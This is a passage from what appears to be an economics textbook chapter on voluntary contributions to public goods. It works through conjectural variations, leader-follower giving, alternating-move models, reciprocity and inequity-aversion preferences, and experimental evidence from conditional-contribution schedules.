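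Solving the first-order condition for x gives the reaction function of a donor who believes in r:

x = (12(1 + r) − y)/(2 + r).

Its slope is −1/(2 + r), which is not usually r.

| Slope both donors believe in | Gift from each | Payoff to each | Actual slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 72 | −1/3 |
| 0 | 4 | 64 | −1/2 |
| −1/2 | 2.4 | 46.1 | −2/3 |
| −2/3 | 1.71 | 35.3 | −3/4 |
| −3/4 | 1.33 | 28.4 | −4/5 |

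Donors who take each other's gifts as given are wrong about how the other reacts, because their reaction functions have a slope of −1/2. If both correct their belief to −1/2, their reaction functions get steeper and the belief is wrong again. A consistent belief r about the slope must satisfy r = −1/(2 + r), or (r + 1)² = 0, whose only solution is r = −1. Each donor then believes that the other will cancel out whatever she gives, so both give nothing.

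In *Consistent conjectures and voluntary contributions to public goods*, Sugden (1985) argued that the standard theory of voluntary giving predicts even less giving if donors correctly anticipate how others will react to their gifts. Some economists had hoped to explain why people give as much as they do by dropping the assumption that donors take others' gifts as given. But if beliefs are correct, each donor expects the others to give less when she gives more, and under most reasonable assumptions nobody gives anything. Since donations do pay for Britain's lifeboats, Sugden concluded that the theory was at fault and looked for an explanation in moral rules instead.

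### The dispute with Cornes and Sandler

Sugden was arguing mainly with Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, whose 1984 model of giving with conjectures concentrated on donors who expect others to give more when they themselves give more. In a footnote that year, Sugden objected that such a model can predict more giving than the ordinary equilibrium only if people's beliefs are wrong or if, implausibly, they want less private consumption as they grow richer.

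Cornes and Sandler replied to Sugden's paper in the same issue of the journal, in *On the consistency of conjectures with public goods* (1985). They argued that if people have incomplete information and learn by making the same decision many times, the assumption that others will not respond is "clearly a very special case". A year later they added that little can be said in general about consistent conjectures without more assumptions.

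Dasgupta (1999), in *Voluntary Contribution to Public Goods*, gives a case in which correct beliefs raise the total, which requires a donor who wants a smaller fund as she grows richer. For example, a resident who can afford a private guard may care less about the one her neighbours share. Suppose Beth is such a donor and gives 6 − 3x/2 when Ann gives x, while Ann's best response to any fixed gift from Beth is 2. If each takes the other's gift as given, Ann gives 2 and Beth gives 3, a total of 5. But if Ann knows that Beth would cut her gift by 1.5 for each unit Ann gives, she knows that giving would shrink the fund. She therefore gives nothing, Beth gives 6, and the total rises to 6. Sugden's claim was about goods that people want more of as they grow richer, so this case shows a limit to the claim but does not refute it.

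Holloway (1995), in *Conjectural variations and public economics*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Sugden's. Holloway reasons that identical people act alike, so each can correctly expect the others to match her gift, and all of them give the efficient amount. But identical people need not act alike, and Cornes and Sandler had already drawn a case in which two identical people settle on different gifts. More importantly, two people may give the same amount without either responding to the other. In the table, donors who expect to be matched both give 6, but if Ann then gave 7, Beth's best gift would fall to 5.67.

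Sugden's result also has a weak point, because the donors' beliefs are false. When both donors believe in a slope of −1, each gives nothing whatever the other gives, so the actual slope is 0. A donor who gives nothing also cannot cut her gift any further. Either donor could raise her payoff from 0 to 36 by giving 6 to the empty fund, but she believes the other would then give 6 less. Possajennikov (2016), in *Evolution of Consistent Conjectures in Semi-Aggregative Representation of Games*, notes that the first-order conditions do not describe the donors' choices in this case.

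The case is also special because each gift benefits both donors equally. Following a 1991 paper by Costrell, Possajennikov lets only part of each gift reach other people. If half of each gift does, the payoff in the two-donor game becomes (12 − x)(x + y/2), and the consistent slope is about −0.27. Correct beliefs still reduce giving, but only slightly, with each donor giving about 4.4 compared with 4.8 if each took the other's gift as given.

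### Do conjectures belong in a one-shot game?

A more basic objection applies to every conjecture except zero. Suppose Ann is about to seal her envelope and changes her gift from 4 to 3. Beth cannot see this, so her gift cannot change. A belief that it will change is false, even if the predicted change matches the slope of Beth's reaction function. That function describes what Beth would do if she expected a different gift from Ann. Bresnahan's test therefore compares a belief about an actual response with a list of hypothetical choices. Possajennikov notes that not everyone accepts the test, and Cornes and Sandler themselves later wrote that they attached no particular importance to consistent conjectures.

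Two defences of conjectures remain. One treats a conjecture as shorthand for a longer game in which players do respond to each other. The other supposes that players have fixed beliefs and that beliefs that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Possajennikov shows that, if the payoffs are well behaved, only consistent conjectures can survive this selection.

The two-donor game shows why a belief in responses can pay.

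| Slope Ann believes in | Slope Beth believes in | Gifts | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 and 4 | 64 and 64 |
| −1/2 | 0 | 0 and 6 | 72 and 36 |
| 0 | −1/2 | 6 and 0 | 36 and 72 |
| −1/2 | −1/2 | 2.4 and 2.4 | 46.1 and 46.1 |

Each donor does better believing in −1/2 than in 0, whichever the other believes, but both do worse if both believe in −1/2 than if both believe in 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Rational conjectures and evolutionary beliefs in public goods games*, McGinty (2021) finds the same dilemma in a model where players choose their beliefs before their contributions, and shows that they end up with consistent conjectures.

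These models avoid the objection by changing the game. Ann's belief earns her 72 only because Beth raises her gift to 6, and Beth has no reason to do that unless she has learned that Ann will give nothing. Possajennikov assumes that players reach the equilibrium that corresponds to their beliefs, whatever those are. That is plausible if they can observe each other, but not if they meet once and move at the same time.

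### Moving first

Ann can get the same 72 without any unusual beliefs if she gives first and Beth sees her gift. Beth then responds with 6 − x/2, and this time it is a real reaction. Ann's payoff is

(12 − x)(x + 6 − x/2) = (144 − x²)/2,

which is highest when x = 0. Ann gives nothing, Beth gives 6, and the fund holds 6 instead of 8. Ann gets 12 × 6 = 72 and Beth gets 6 × 6 = 36, whereas each gets 64 when they choose simultaneously. Economists call this a *Stackelberg* outcome, with Ann as the leader and Beth as the follower.

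Ann gives less when she moves first because Beth cuts her own gift by half a unit for each unit Ann gives. At gifts of 4 each, another unit in the fund is worth 8 to Ann, and giving a unit costs her 8. When she moves first, a unit she gives adds only half a unit to the fund, so it is worth 4 to her and still costs 8. Beth might want to threaten to give nothing unless Ann gives too. But if Ann gave nothing, carrying out the threat would leave Beth with 0 instead of 36, so Ann need not believe it if Beth cares only about her own payoff.

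Varian compared the two orders of moves when donors value the good differently. In the main case, every dollar a donor keeps is worth the same to her. Suppose Ann's payoff is 6 ln G + k and Beth's is 4 ln G + k, where G is the total in the fund and k is the money the donor keeps. Ann wants the fund to reach 6 and Beth wants it to reach 4.

| Order | Ann gives | Beth gives | Fund | Ann's payoff | Beth's payoff |
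|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 6 | 0 | 6 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| Beth first | 0 or more, as needed to reach 6: here 6 | 0 | 6 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| Ann first | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

If Beth, who values the good less, moves first, nothing changes. If Ann moves first, she can give nothing and leave Beth to provide the whole fund, which is then smaller. But if Beth wanted a fund of only 1, Ann would do better to give 6 herself.

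Moving first is worth about 3.6 to Ann and 5.6 to Beth, so Beth would win an auction for the first move, and the fund would hold 6. Varian proves that, among donors of this kind, the one who values the public good least bids the most. Varian also shows that if donors want more of both the public and the private good as they grow richer, neither the leader's gift nor the total is ever larger than in the simultaneous game.

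Laboratory evidence supports only part of this. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) reports an experiment with pairs of people and payoffs like those in Varian's model. Total contributions were lower when people gave in sequence, as the theory predicts. But some second movers punished a low first gift by giving less than their best response, so first movers gave more than predicted and gained no advantage from going first. In the two-donor game, Beth could punish Ann for giving nothing by giving 3 instead of 6, which would lower Beth's payoff by 9 and Ann's by 36.

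When people can choose when to give, they seem to avoid the order that reduces total giving. In the experiment in *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), participants avoided the sequence in which the person who values the good most commits to a low gift.

### When donors can add to their gifts

Ann's advantage as leader depends on her giving only once. After Beth has given 6, Ann's best gift is 3, so she would like to add 3 to the fund. If Beth foresees this, she has no reason to give 6.

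Romano and Yildirim (2003), in *On the endogeneity of Cournot–Nash and Stackelberg equilibria*, study games in which two players choose initial amounts at the same time, see each other's choices, and then choose at the same time how much to add. They cannot take anything back, and their payoffs depend only on their final amounts. In the two-donor game, if Ann starts with nothing and Beth starts with 4 or less, both end up at 4 after the second round. If Beth started with 6 instead, Ann would add 3 and Beth would get 6 × 9 = 54, which is less than the 64 she gets when both give 4. The outcome is therefore 4 each, as in the simultaneous game.

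Romano and Yildirim prove that the simultaneous outcome is the only equilibrium exactly when neither player would contribute more as a leader than in the simultaneous game. A leader can commit to a large contribution because she cannot take it back, but she cannot credibly promise not to add to a small one.

The leader chooses more than in the simultaneous game if the product of two signs is positive, and less if it is negative. The first sign is positive if she gains when the other player's amount rises, and the second is positive if the other player's reaction function rises. A donor gains from the other's gift, and the other's reaction function falls, so the product is negative and the leader gives less.

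In the quadratic game with c = 1/4, both signs are positive. A leader contributes 22/7 (about 3.14) instead of 8/3, and the follower responds with about 2.79. The leader's payoff rises from 6.22 to 6.32 and the follower's to 7.02. If players can add to their contributions but not withdraw them, the simultaneous outcome is no longer an equilibrium, because either player could gain by starting with 22/7. There are two equilibria, one with each player leading. Each player would rather follow, and the theory does not determine who leads.

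With Cournot's two springs, both signs are negative and the product is positive again. A leader sells 45 and the follower sells 22.5, compared with 30 each in the simultaneous game. If the owners can add to their output but not reduce it, there is a range of equilibria in which one owner sells any amount from 30 to 45 and the other sells his best reply. The simultaneous outcome is still an equilibrium because an owner who has already produced 30 cannot cut back when his rival produces more.

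Romano and Yildirim also find that extra rounds do not change the set of equilibria if players do not discount the future. Even slight discounting reduces the range of equilibria in games like Cournot's to at most three possible outcomes. For ordinary gifts to a common fund, these results make the leader's advantage look fragile, because it depends on a donor who can commit to giving no more, and most charities accept a second gift.

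### Taking turns

Maskin and Tirole model players who actually react to each other. Two firms take turns choosing a quantity, forever, and each quantity stays in place for two periods, so a firm always knows its rival's current quantity when it moves. Each firm maximises the sum of its profits, multiplied by a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1 for each period of delay. A patient firm has a δ close to 1. Maskin and Tirole assume that a firm's choice depends only on its rival's current quantity, so its strategy is a reaction function in the literal sense. In equilibrium, each firm's function is the best plan given the other's, whatever the current quantities are.

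Cournot's model covers the two-donor game with the same mathematics. If Ann keeps k and Beth keeps m, the fund holds 24 − k − m, and Ann's payoff is k × (24 − k − m). This is also the profit of a seller in his model who sells k units of water when the price is 24 minus total sales.

Maskin and Tirole solve for reaction functions that are straight lines. The size of the slope, b, is the solution between 0 and 1/2 of

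δ²b⁴ + 2δb² − 2(1 + δ)b + 1 = 0.

In the two-donor game the results are as follows, where y is the other donor's current gift.

| Discount factor | Reaction function | Long-run gift | Long-run payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 − 0.5y | 4 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 4.78 − 0.38y | 3.45 | 59.0 |
| close to 1 | 4.05 − 0.30y | 3.13 | 55.5 |

The reaction functions coincide with Cournot's when δ is 0. A donor who cares only about the current period gains nothing by influencing the other's next gift, and the other's current gift really is fixed, so she chooses her ordinary best response. Best-response dynamics in which players take turns are therefore rational for players who don't care about the future.

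Donors who care about the future give less than donors who don't. When each gives about 4, Ann loses almost nothing this period by giving slightly less, and Beth will respond by giving more next period. Beth has the same incentive, so both give less and end up worse off. Maskin and Tirole show that the gifts converge to their long-run level from any starting point, and that sellers likewise compete harder as they grow more patient.

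Shortening the time between moves has the same effect as making the firms more patient, so it moves them further from Cournot's outcome. If both firms moved at the same time in every period and still looked only at current conditions, they would always choose Cournot's quantities. High costs of changing quantities also bring the long-run outcome back to Cournot's.

The model also gives conjectures a clearer meaning. The long-run gift is what donors would give in the one-shot game if each believed in a response of −δb, the slope of the other's real reaction function multiplied by the discount factor. For very patient donors this response is about −0.30, and each gives about 3.13. The conjecture is now a correct belief about an actual response. The slope of −1, at which nobody gives anything, came from requiring beliefs to match reaction functions in the one-shot game, where nobody reacts.

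## Players who want to reciprocate

The donors in the last section cared only about their own payoffs, and each wanted to give less when the other gave more. But many people give more when others do. Sugden cites experiments by Bryan and Test from 1967 in which people contributed more after seeing others contribute. A wish to return what others give can turn a falling reaction function into a rising one, and can give a game with one equilibrium many. Sugden described this wish as a moral rule that limits how far people pursue their own interests, while later economists included it in the payoff.

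### A duty to match

Sugden's *principle of reciprocity* applies to any group you belong to. Suppose every other member contributes at least some amount x to a public good. If the single contribution you would most like every member to make is at least x, you must also contribute at least x. The principle never requires you to give more than everybody else or to contribute alone when the others refuse.

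The formal version has two definitions. Take a list of contributions q, a group G and a member i of that group. Hold the contributions of everyone outside G fixed, and let qᵢᴳ be the common contribution by all members of G that i would like best. Person i meets her *obligation* to G if at least one of these is true:

- qᵢ ≥ qᵢᴳ, so she gives at least what she would want everyone in the group to give.
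- qᵢ ≥ qⱼ for some other member j, so at least one other member gives no more than she does.

If a group has a single member, the second condition cannot hold, and the first requires her to give at least the amount that is best for her, given what everyone else gives. Sugden calls this an obligation to oneself, and it brings ordinary self-interest into the theory. In an *equilibrium*, each person gives the smallest amount that meets her obligations to all her groups.

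In the two-donor game, Ann belongs to two groups, herself alone and the pair with Beth. As a group of one, she must give at least 6 − y/2, where y is Beth's gift. The amount she would most like each of them to give is 6, so as a member of the pair she must give at least 6 or y, whichever is smaller. Her reaction function is the larger of these two minimums.

| Beth's gift | Ann's gift if she cares only about her payoff | Ann's gift under the principle |
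|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |

The function falls until Beth gives 4, rises one for one until she gives 6, and is flat after that. Every common gift from 4, the ordinary equilibrium, to 6, the efficient amount, is therefore an equilibrium, and there are no others. Sugden proves that this pattern is general. When Beth raises her gift, Ann can respond by raising hers only if the two gifts were already equal. If Beth was giving less than Ann, Ann cuts her gift or leaves it unchanged, and if Beth was giving more than Ann, Ann leaves it unchanged.

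When both give 5, each gets 70. Ann could get 72.25 by cutting her own gift to 3.5, but the principle forbids it. When both give 4, each gets 64. Each would rather that both gave 6 and got 72, but neither has a duty to go first. Sugden calls this the *assurance problem*, a name he takes from Amartya Sen. The problem gets worse as the group grows. With eleven donors, any equal gift from 1 to 6 is an equilibrium, and the payoff to each donor ranges from 121 to 396.

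### Donors who differ

Sugden proves that an equilibrium always exists by building one. Everyone starts by contributing nothing. The largest group whose members would all like a small joint increase makes it. Then the largest such group within that one makes another, and so on until no group is willing to continue.

Suppose Ann has an income of 15 and Beth has 9. They raise their gifts together to 4.5 each, the common gift that Beth likes best. Ann then raises hers to 5.25, her best response to Beth's 4.5. The fund holds 9.75, compared with 8 in the ordinary equilibrium and 12 at the efficient level. Sugden shows that an equilibrium can be efficient only if everyone would choose the same common contribution, so he expects communities with similar incomes and tastes to do better at funding public goods.

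This leaves Beth with about 44 and Ann with about 95, whereas in the ordinary equilibrium Beth gave 1 and each woman got 64. The result depends on measuring contributions in dollars. If the principle applies to shares of income instead, both women would like everyone to give half, and gifts of 7.5 and 4.5, which add up to the efficient 12, are an equilibrium. Sugden leaves open whether "effort" means hours, dollars or a share of income, and admits this makes the theory hard to test against existing data on charitable giving.

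### Why Sugden rejected utility maximisation

Sugden concluded that self-interested donors would not pay for Britain's lifeboats. He argued that assuming they also care about one another's welfare leads "back to square one". If several people care about Beth's welfare, her welfare becomes a public good, and each of them would rather somebody else paid for it.

Altruism also predicts the wrong response to other people's gifts. If Ann's colleagues give more to the office party, an altruistic Ann concludes that her own money will do more good elsewhere. Sugden adds that people often support goods they use themselves, such as their workplace union or their children's playgroup. An altruist with a small sum to give would probably choose famine relief instead.

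Sugden also rejected a stricter moral rule, that each person should give what she would like everyone to give, whatever the others do. Some economists had called this rule Kantian. Under it, both donors would always give 6. Sugden thought few people would accept a duty to help those who refuse to help them, and the rule cannot explain why voluntary funding often fails.

The principle of reciprocity allows for both success and failure, which Sugden sees as a strength. It is also a weakness, because a theory that permits any common gift from 4 to 6 rules out little. Some of its other predictions are sharper, such as that hardly anyone should give much more than everybody else.

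A second difficulty is that donors have to know what others give. That is easy in an office collection, but people who put coins in a lifeboat tin have little idea what others gave, and the lifeboats were one of Sugden's main examples.

Sugden's arguments are also consistent with people maximising something. Suppose we subtract 12 from Ann's payoff for every unit by which her gift falls short of Beth's gift or 6, whichever is smaller. Maximising this payoff gives the reaction function in the table. His arguments count against payoffs that depend only on a donor's own consumption and on how well off other people are, but a payoff can also depend on how a person's behaviour compares with other people's.

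### Kindness as part of the payoff

Matthew Rabin proposed a payoff of this kind in 1993, and Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended his approach in 2004 to games in which players move at different times. Dufwenberg and Patel (2015), in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, state the 2004 version for simultaneous choices. Ann's *kindness* to Beth is the payoff that Ann believes she is giving Beth, minus the average of the highest and lowest payoffs that she could have given her. Ann's utility is

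her own payoff + Y × (her kindness to Beth) × (Beth's kindness to her, as Ann sees it),

where Y is zero or more and measures how much Ann cares about reciprocating. The product is positive if both are kind or both are unkind, so Ann likes to return either.

Take the linear game of the laboratory with two players who have 12 each, and let every unit in the pot pay 0.7 to both. Ann's payoff is 12 − x + 0.7(x + y). Her gift is worth 0.7x to Beth, and the average of the best and worst she could do is 0.7 × 6, so her kindness is 0.7(x − 6). Beth's kindness is 0.7(y − 6) by the same reasoning. One more unit from Ann therefore changes her utility by

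−0.3 + 0.49Y(y − 6).

This does not depend on x, so Ann gives everything or nothing. If Y is 0.3, she gives 12 when she expects more than about 8 from Beth, and nothing when she expects less. If Beth has the same preferences, both giving 12 and both giving 0 are equilibria. When both give 0, each thinks the other unkind and is unkind in return. Both giving about 8 is also an equilibrium, where each is indifferent among all amounts. If Y is below about 0.1 for both, the only equilibrium is for both to give nothing.

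How kind an action is depends on what the person taking it believes it will do. Suppose a project needs two volunteers out of three people. If Beth knows that Carol has volunteered and stays out herself, she deprives Ann of the project. If Beth thinks that nobody else has volunteered, she expects her staying out to make no difference, and Ann has nothing to resent. Ann's best response therefore depends on what she thinks Beth believes. Theorists call games whose payoffs depend on beliefs in this way *psychological games*, and in equilibrium all these beliefs must be correct.

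### Disliking unequal payoffs

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, offered an explanation that does not involve kindness. They argued that many puzzling results from experiments make sense if some people care about equity. With two players, a person's utility is

own payoff − α × (how far she is behind) − β × (how far she is ahead).

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is below 1.

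In the linear game that returns 0.7, both players get the same amount from the pot, so whoever gives less is ahead by the difference between the gifts. While Ann's gift is smaller than Beth's, each extra unit costs Ann 0.3 in money and reduces her lead by 1, which is worth β to her. If β is above 0.3, she keeps adding until the gifts are equal. She stops there because any further unit would cost her 0.3 and also put her behind. Her reaction function is b(y) = y.

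For example, if Beth gives 10 and Ann gives nothing, Ann earns 19 and Beth earns 9. With β = 0.5, Ann's utility is 19 − 0.5 × (19 − 9) = 14, so she does better by matching Beth's contribution, which gives her 16. With β = 0.2, her utility from giving nothing is 17, so she gives nothing.

If both players have a β above 0.3, any equal contributions from 0 to 12 are an equilibrium, and the money each earns ranges from 12 to 16.80. If only the first player has a β above 0.3, the second gives 0 and the first does the same.

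A person who dislikes inequality would match a gift that a computer had chosen on Beth's behalf, because only the payoffs matter to her. A person who returns kindness would have no reason to match it, because Beth did not choose it. The two motives also give different reaction functions in this game. A player who dislikes inequality gives exactly what the other player gives, while the gift of a player who returns kindness jumps from nothing to everything.

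In the two-donor game, inequality aversion can even reduce giving. If α and β are both 1/2, every common gift from 3 to 6 is an equilibrium, whereas Sugden's range starts at 4. If Beth gives 3, a selfish Ann would give 4.5 and get 56.25, while Beth would get 67.50. An inequality-averse Ann would rather match the 3, which gives both of them 54. Sugden's donors never give less than they would out of self-interest, because they have an obligation to themselves.

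### Managers with feelings

*Reciprocity, Inequity Aversion, and Oligopolistic Competition* (Santos-Pinto 2007) applies both theories to Cournot's sellers, whose game has the same mathematics as the two-donor game. When managers have Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, their reaction functions fall, then rise along the diagonal, then fall again. For the two springs with p = 90 − D, and α and β both 1/2, any equal quantities from 22.5 (the joint optimum) to 33.75 are an equilibrium. The ordinary equilibrium is 30 each.

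The manager who least minds being ahead determines the lower end of the range of equilibria, and the one who least minds being behind determines the upper end. So if even one manager cares only about profit, the ordinary equilibrium is the only one. If managers' preferences vary at random, a large market is likely to include a manager who cares almost only about profit, so the range shrinks as the number of firms grows.

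Santos-Pinto also considers managers who reciprocate. Each has a view of how much the rival should sell to be fair. A manager puts a positive weight on the rival's profit if the rival sells less than that, and a negative weight if the rival sells more. In this example, the weight is 0.01 for each unit of difference.

| What each owner thinks fair | Equilibrium quantity | Income of each |
|---|---|---|
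| 20 | 31.2 | 863 |
| 30 | 30 | 900 |
| 40 | 28.9 | 930 |

If the fair amount is the ordinary equilibrium quantity, nothing changes, because neither owner has anything to reward or punish. Owners with generous standards reward each other by selling less, at the buyers' expense. This would look like collusion to an outsider unaware of their feelings.

The results depend on the managers' idea of fairness, which Santos-Pinto takes as given. Santos-Pinto also assumes that the wish to reciprocate is weak enough for best responses to remain downward-sloping. The proofs rely on supermodular games and fail without this assumption.

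### When reciprocity removes equilibria

So far, reciprocity has only added equilibria, and the economist Joel Sobel wrote in 2005 that it tends to do so in standard examples. Dufwenberg and Patel found a game in which it can remove them. A boss emails the staff to ask for exactly two union representatives. Representation is worth 1 to each person, and serving costs each representative 0.5. If too few people volunteer, nobody bears a cost. With three staff, any two could be the volunteers, so there are three equilibria in which they get representation.

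Suppose extra volunteers share the work, so that each of three volunteers bears a cost of 1/3. Ann and Beth care strongly about reciprocating with each other (Y = 6), and Carol does not care about it at all. If Ann and Carol volunteer and Beth doesn't, Ann is being kind to Beth, who would get nothing without her. If Beth joined, Ann's cost would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Returning Ann's kindness is worth 1/2 to Beth and costs her 1/3, so she volunteers. Carol then drops out because the other two can manage without her. The only equilibrium in which each player would lose by changing their own choice is the one where Ann and Beth volunteer.

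Beth's only reason to join Ann is to reciprocate her kindness, and she can do that only if volunteers share the cost. Without cost-sharing, an extra volunteer helps nobody.

Small changes can also undo the result. If a fourth person joins who, like Carol, neither reciprocates nor receives reciprocity, those two could volunteer instead of Ann and Beth, and there are two equilibria again. If everybody reciprocates strongly with everybody, the equilibrium is unique only when the task needs all but one of them. For some preferences, no equilibrium of this kind exists. Dufwenberg and Patel also assume that the players know one another's feelings, which is more plausible in a small office than in a large charity.

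Social preferences can also narrow down the equilibria in networks. *Social preferences on networks* (Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2024) adds them to Bramoullé and Kranton's game. In the line of three people who each want a total of 6, either the middle person gives 6 or the two ends give 6 each. If all three dislike inequality, even slightly, only the second remains an equilibrium. When only the middle person gives, she is behind and wants to give a little less, while the ends are ahead and want to give a little more. Each change encourages the other. When the ends give, the middle person already benefits from 12, so a slight concern for the others does not make her give.

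The surviving equilibrium favours the person with the best position, so disliking inequality does not lead to equality here. In an experiment, Rezaei and colleagues found that groups whose members had compatible preferences reached the predicted equilibria more often and settled faster. They found no evidence that social preferences made payoffs more equal or more efficient, and most choices were close to the equilibria for selfish players.

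### Asking people for their reaction functions

In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published a method for measuring how people want to respond to one another. Groups of four play the linear game once. Each person has 20 tokens, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each member. Each person first chooses an ordinary contribution, then fills in a *conditional-contribution schedule* listing what they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20. A random draw picks one member whose schedule will count, and the other three members' ordinary contributions determine which entry applies. Any entry might affect a person's earnings, so people have a reason to take each one seriously.

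Someone who cares only about money should write 0 in all 21 places. Of the 44 participants, 30 per cent did so. Half gave more when the others gave more, and 14 per cent had schedules that rose and then fell as the others gave more. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, report similar figures from later studies.

| Experiment | Participants | Always give 0 | Give more when others do |
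|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001 | 44 | 30% | 50% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010 | 140 | 23% | 52% |
| Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia, 2012 | 136 | 15% | 71% |
| Fallucchi and colleagues, 2022 | 148 | 22% | 53% |

These categories group together many different schedules. In six earlier studies, 551 people produced 397 different schedules. Fallucchi and colleagues therefore assign each schedule to the nearest of five simple patterns. In their own sample, 32 per cent were closest to giving nothing, 27 per cent to matching the others' average, 22 per cent to giving half of it, 16 per cent to always giving 10, and 3 per cent to always giving 20.

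People might match others out of habit or confusion. Fallucchi and colleagues tested this by giving the same people three more games, in which the contribution that earned a person the most was above zero. In one game, this amount was always 7. As the others gave more, it fell from 9 to 4 in the second game and rose from 4 to 11 in the third. Giving less than this amount lowers everyone's earnings, including the giver's, but someone who matched out of habit would still do so whenever the others gave very little.

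In the other games, the people who matched in the linear game typically chose the amount that earned them the most when the others gave less than about 7, and matched when the others gave more. In the game where the selfish best response falls, their typical contribution fell and then rose as the others gave more. Only four of the 148 participants regularly made choices that hurt everyone in all three games.

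The typical schedule has the same shape as the reaction function that Sugden's principle gives in the two-donor game. People contribute the self-interested amount while it is more than matching would require, and match after that. The evidence covers about a quarter of the participants, but it supports his account over its rivals. Fallucchi and colleagues calculate that exact matching in these games would require α = 4 and β = 2 in Fehr and Schmidt's payoff. Both values are far above those people show elsewhere, and β would exceed its limit of 1. People with these values would also match low contributions, so their schedules would not bend at 7. The pleasure of giving would explain the bend only if it happened to begin at that point.

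Fallucchi and colleagues prefer a payoff that penalizes people for falling short of a social norm, which is the others' average contribution. It equals the person's earnings minus ρ times the square of her shortfall, with no penalty for giving more than the average. If ρ is above 0.88, a person matches the others' average in all four games whenever they give more than her selfish best response. The typical schedules of people who give about half of the others' average fit a ρ between 0.015 and 0.03.

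The ordinary contributions averaged 11.1 under strategic substitutes and 9.7 under complements, whereas Potters and Suetens found more cooperation under complements. In their experiment, the same pairs met repeatedly, so a generous player could see her partner respond. In the newer experiment, people chose once and learned nothing about the others until the end. Some may have expected others to reciprocate, but Fallucchi and colleagues call the ordering difficult to explain.

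### Fixed points of measured schedules

A schedule shows how much a person wants to give in response to each amount the other gives, so we can treat it as her reaction function and look for fixed points. If two people match each other exactly, every common contribution is an equilibrium. If one gives only half of what the other gives, while the other still matches, the only equilibrium is for both to give zero. If one always gives 3 and the other matches, the only equilibrium is for both to give 3.

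Wolff, in *What are the equilibria in linear public-good experiments?*, did this for three versions of the linear game. He let people choose from only six contribution levels, so that in three-player groups he could ask about every combination of the other two contributions. Asking only about their average wouldn't be enough, because someone may respond differently to gifts of 8 and 8 than to gifts of 0 and 16. He then computed the equilibria of every group that the participants in each version could form. The figures in brackets are the predictions of Fehr and Schmidt's model, with the preferences they estimated for the population.

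| Share of possible groups | Three players, return 0.5 | Two players, return 0.75 | Two players, return 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only equilibrium is zero | 60.1% (93.6%) | 29.8% (51%) | 38.1% (84%) |
| Only equilibrium is positive | 2.1% (0%) | 11.5% (0%) | 26.4% (0%) |
| Several equilibria | 37.7% (6.4%) | 57.0% (49%) | 31.3% (16%) |
| None in pure strategies | 0.1% (0%) | 1.7% (0%) | 4.2% (0%) |

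About 38 per cent of the three-player groups had several equilibria, compared with a prediction of about 6 per cent. In 21 per cent of groups, players gave at least four fifths of their money on average in one of the equilibria. The prediction is low because matching requires a β above 0.5 when the return is 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt put 40 per cent of people above that level, so the chance that three randomly chosen people are all above it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent.

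The groups in this calculation never met, so it shows which equilibria their preferences allow, not what they would do. It also assumes that people respond to expected contributions as they do to observed ones. Wolff cites an experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia to support this. The results for a return of 2/3 are less reliable, because a fifth of the 82 participants had schedules that fitted no standard type.

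### Does anyone play these equilibria?

People in a one-shot experiment don't know one another's preferences, so they may be unable to find such an equilibrium. In an experiment by Healy, participants correctly predicted how their opponent ranked the four possible outcomes in only 64 per cent of games.

In *Predicting Voluntary Contributions by 'Revealed-Preference Nash-Equilibrium'*, Wolff tested the computed equilibria on eight data sets from one-shot games, six of them from other researchers' studies. For each data set, he predicted the share of people who would choose each of the six contribution levels. When a group had several equilibria, he assumed it would play the one with the highest joint payoff. The table shows the typical error in the predicted shares, in percentage points (the square root of Wolff's mean squared error).

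| Players, return, participants | Selfish equilibrium | Fehr and Schmidt | Arifovic and Ledyard | Computed from schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.6, 300 | 28 | 22 | 24 | 9 |
| 2, 0.7, 72 | 32 | 26 | 13 | 10 |
| 2, 0.75, 410 | 37 | 25 | 21 | 14 |
| 3, 0.5, 87 | 25 | 19 | 10 | 12 |
| 3, 0.5, 150 | 27 | 22 | 14 | 14 |
| 3, 0.5, 303 | 21 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| 2, 2/3, 72 (new) | 35 | 28 | 16 | 11 |
| 2, 2/3, 70 (new, schedules shown) | 26 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

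The schedules came from different people than those whose choices Wolff was predicting, so he could not have fitted his predictions to those choices. His predictions did better than the selfish equilibrium and Fehr and Schmidt's model in all eight cases. Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard's model, designed specifically for public-good experiments, does about as well as Wolff's predictions in three-player games but worse in two-player games.

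In the last experiment, participants saw the schedule their partner had filled in earlier in the session, which brings the game closer to the theory's assumption that players know one another's preferences. The predictions were most accurate in this experiment. In the other new experiment, the predictions were more accurate for participants who were fairly sure what others would do (a typical error of 7 points) than for those who were not (16 points).

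Predicting individuals is harder. Wolff combined each participant's own schedule with the partner's to predict one choice out of six. He was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the selfish equilibrium and for Fehr and Schmidt's model. Among people who filled in their schedules consistently and expected others to do the same, he was right 65 per cent of the time, but the selfish prediction was right for 57 per cent.

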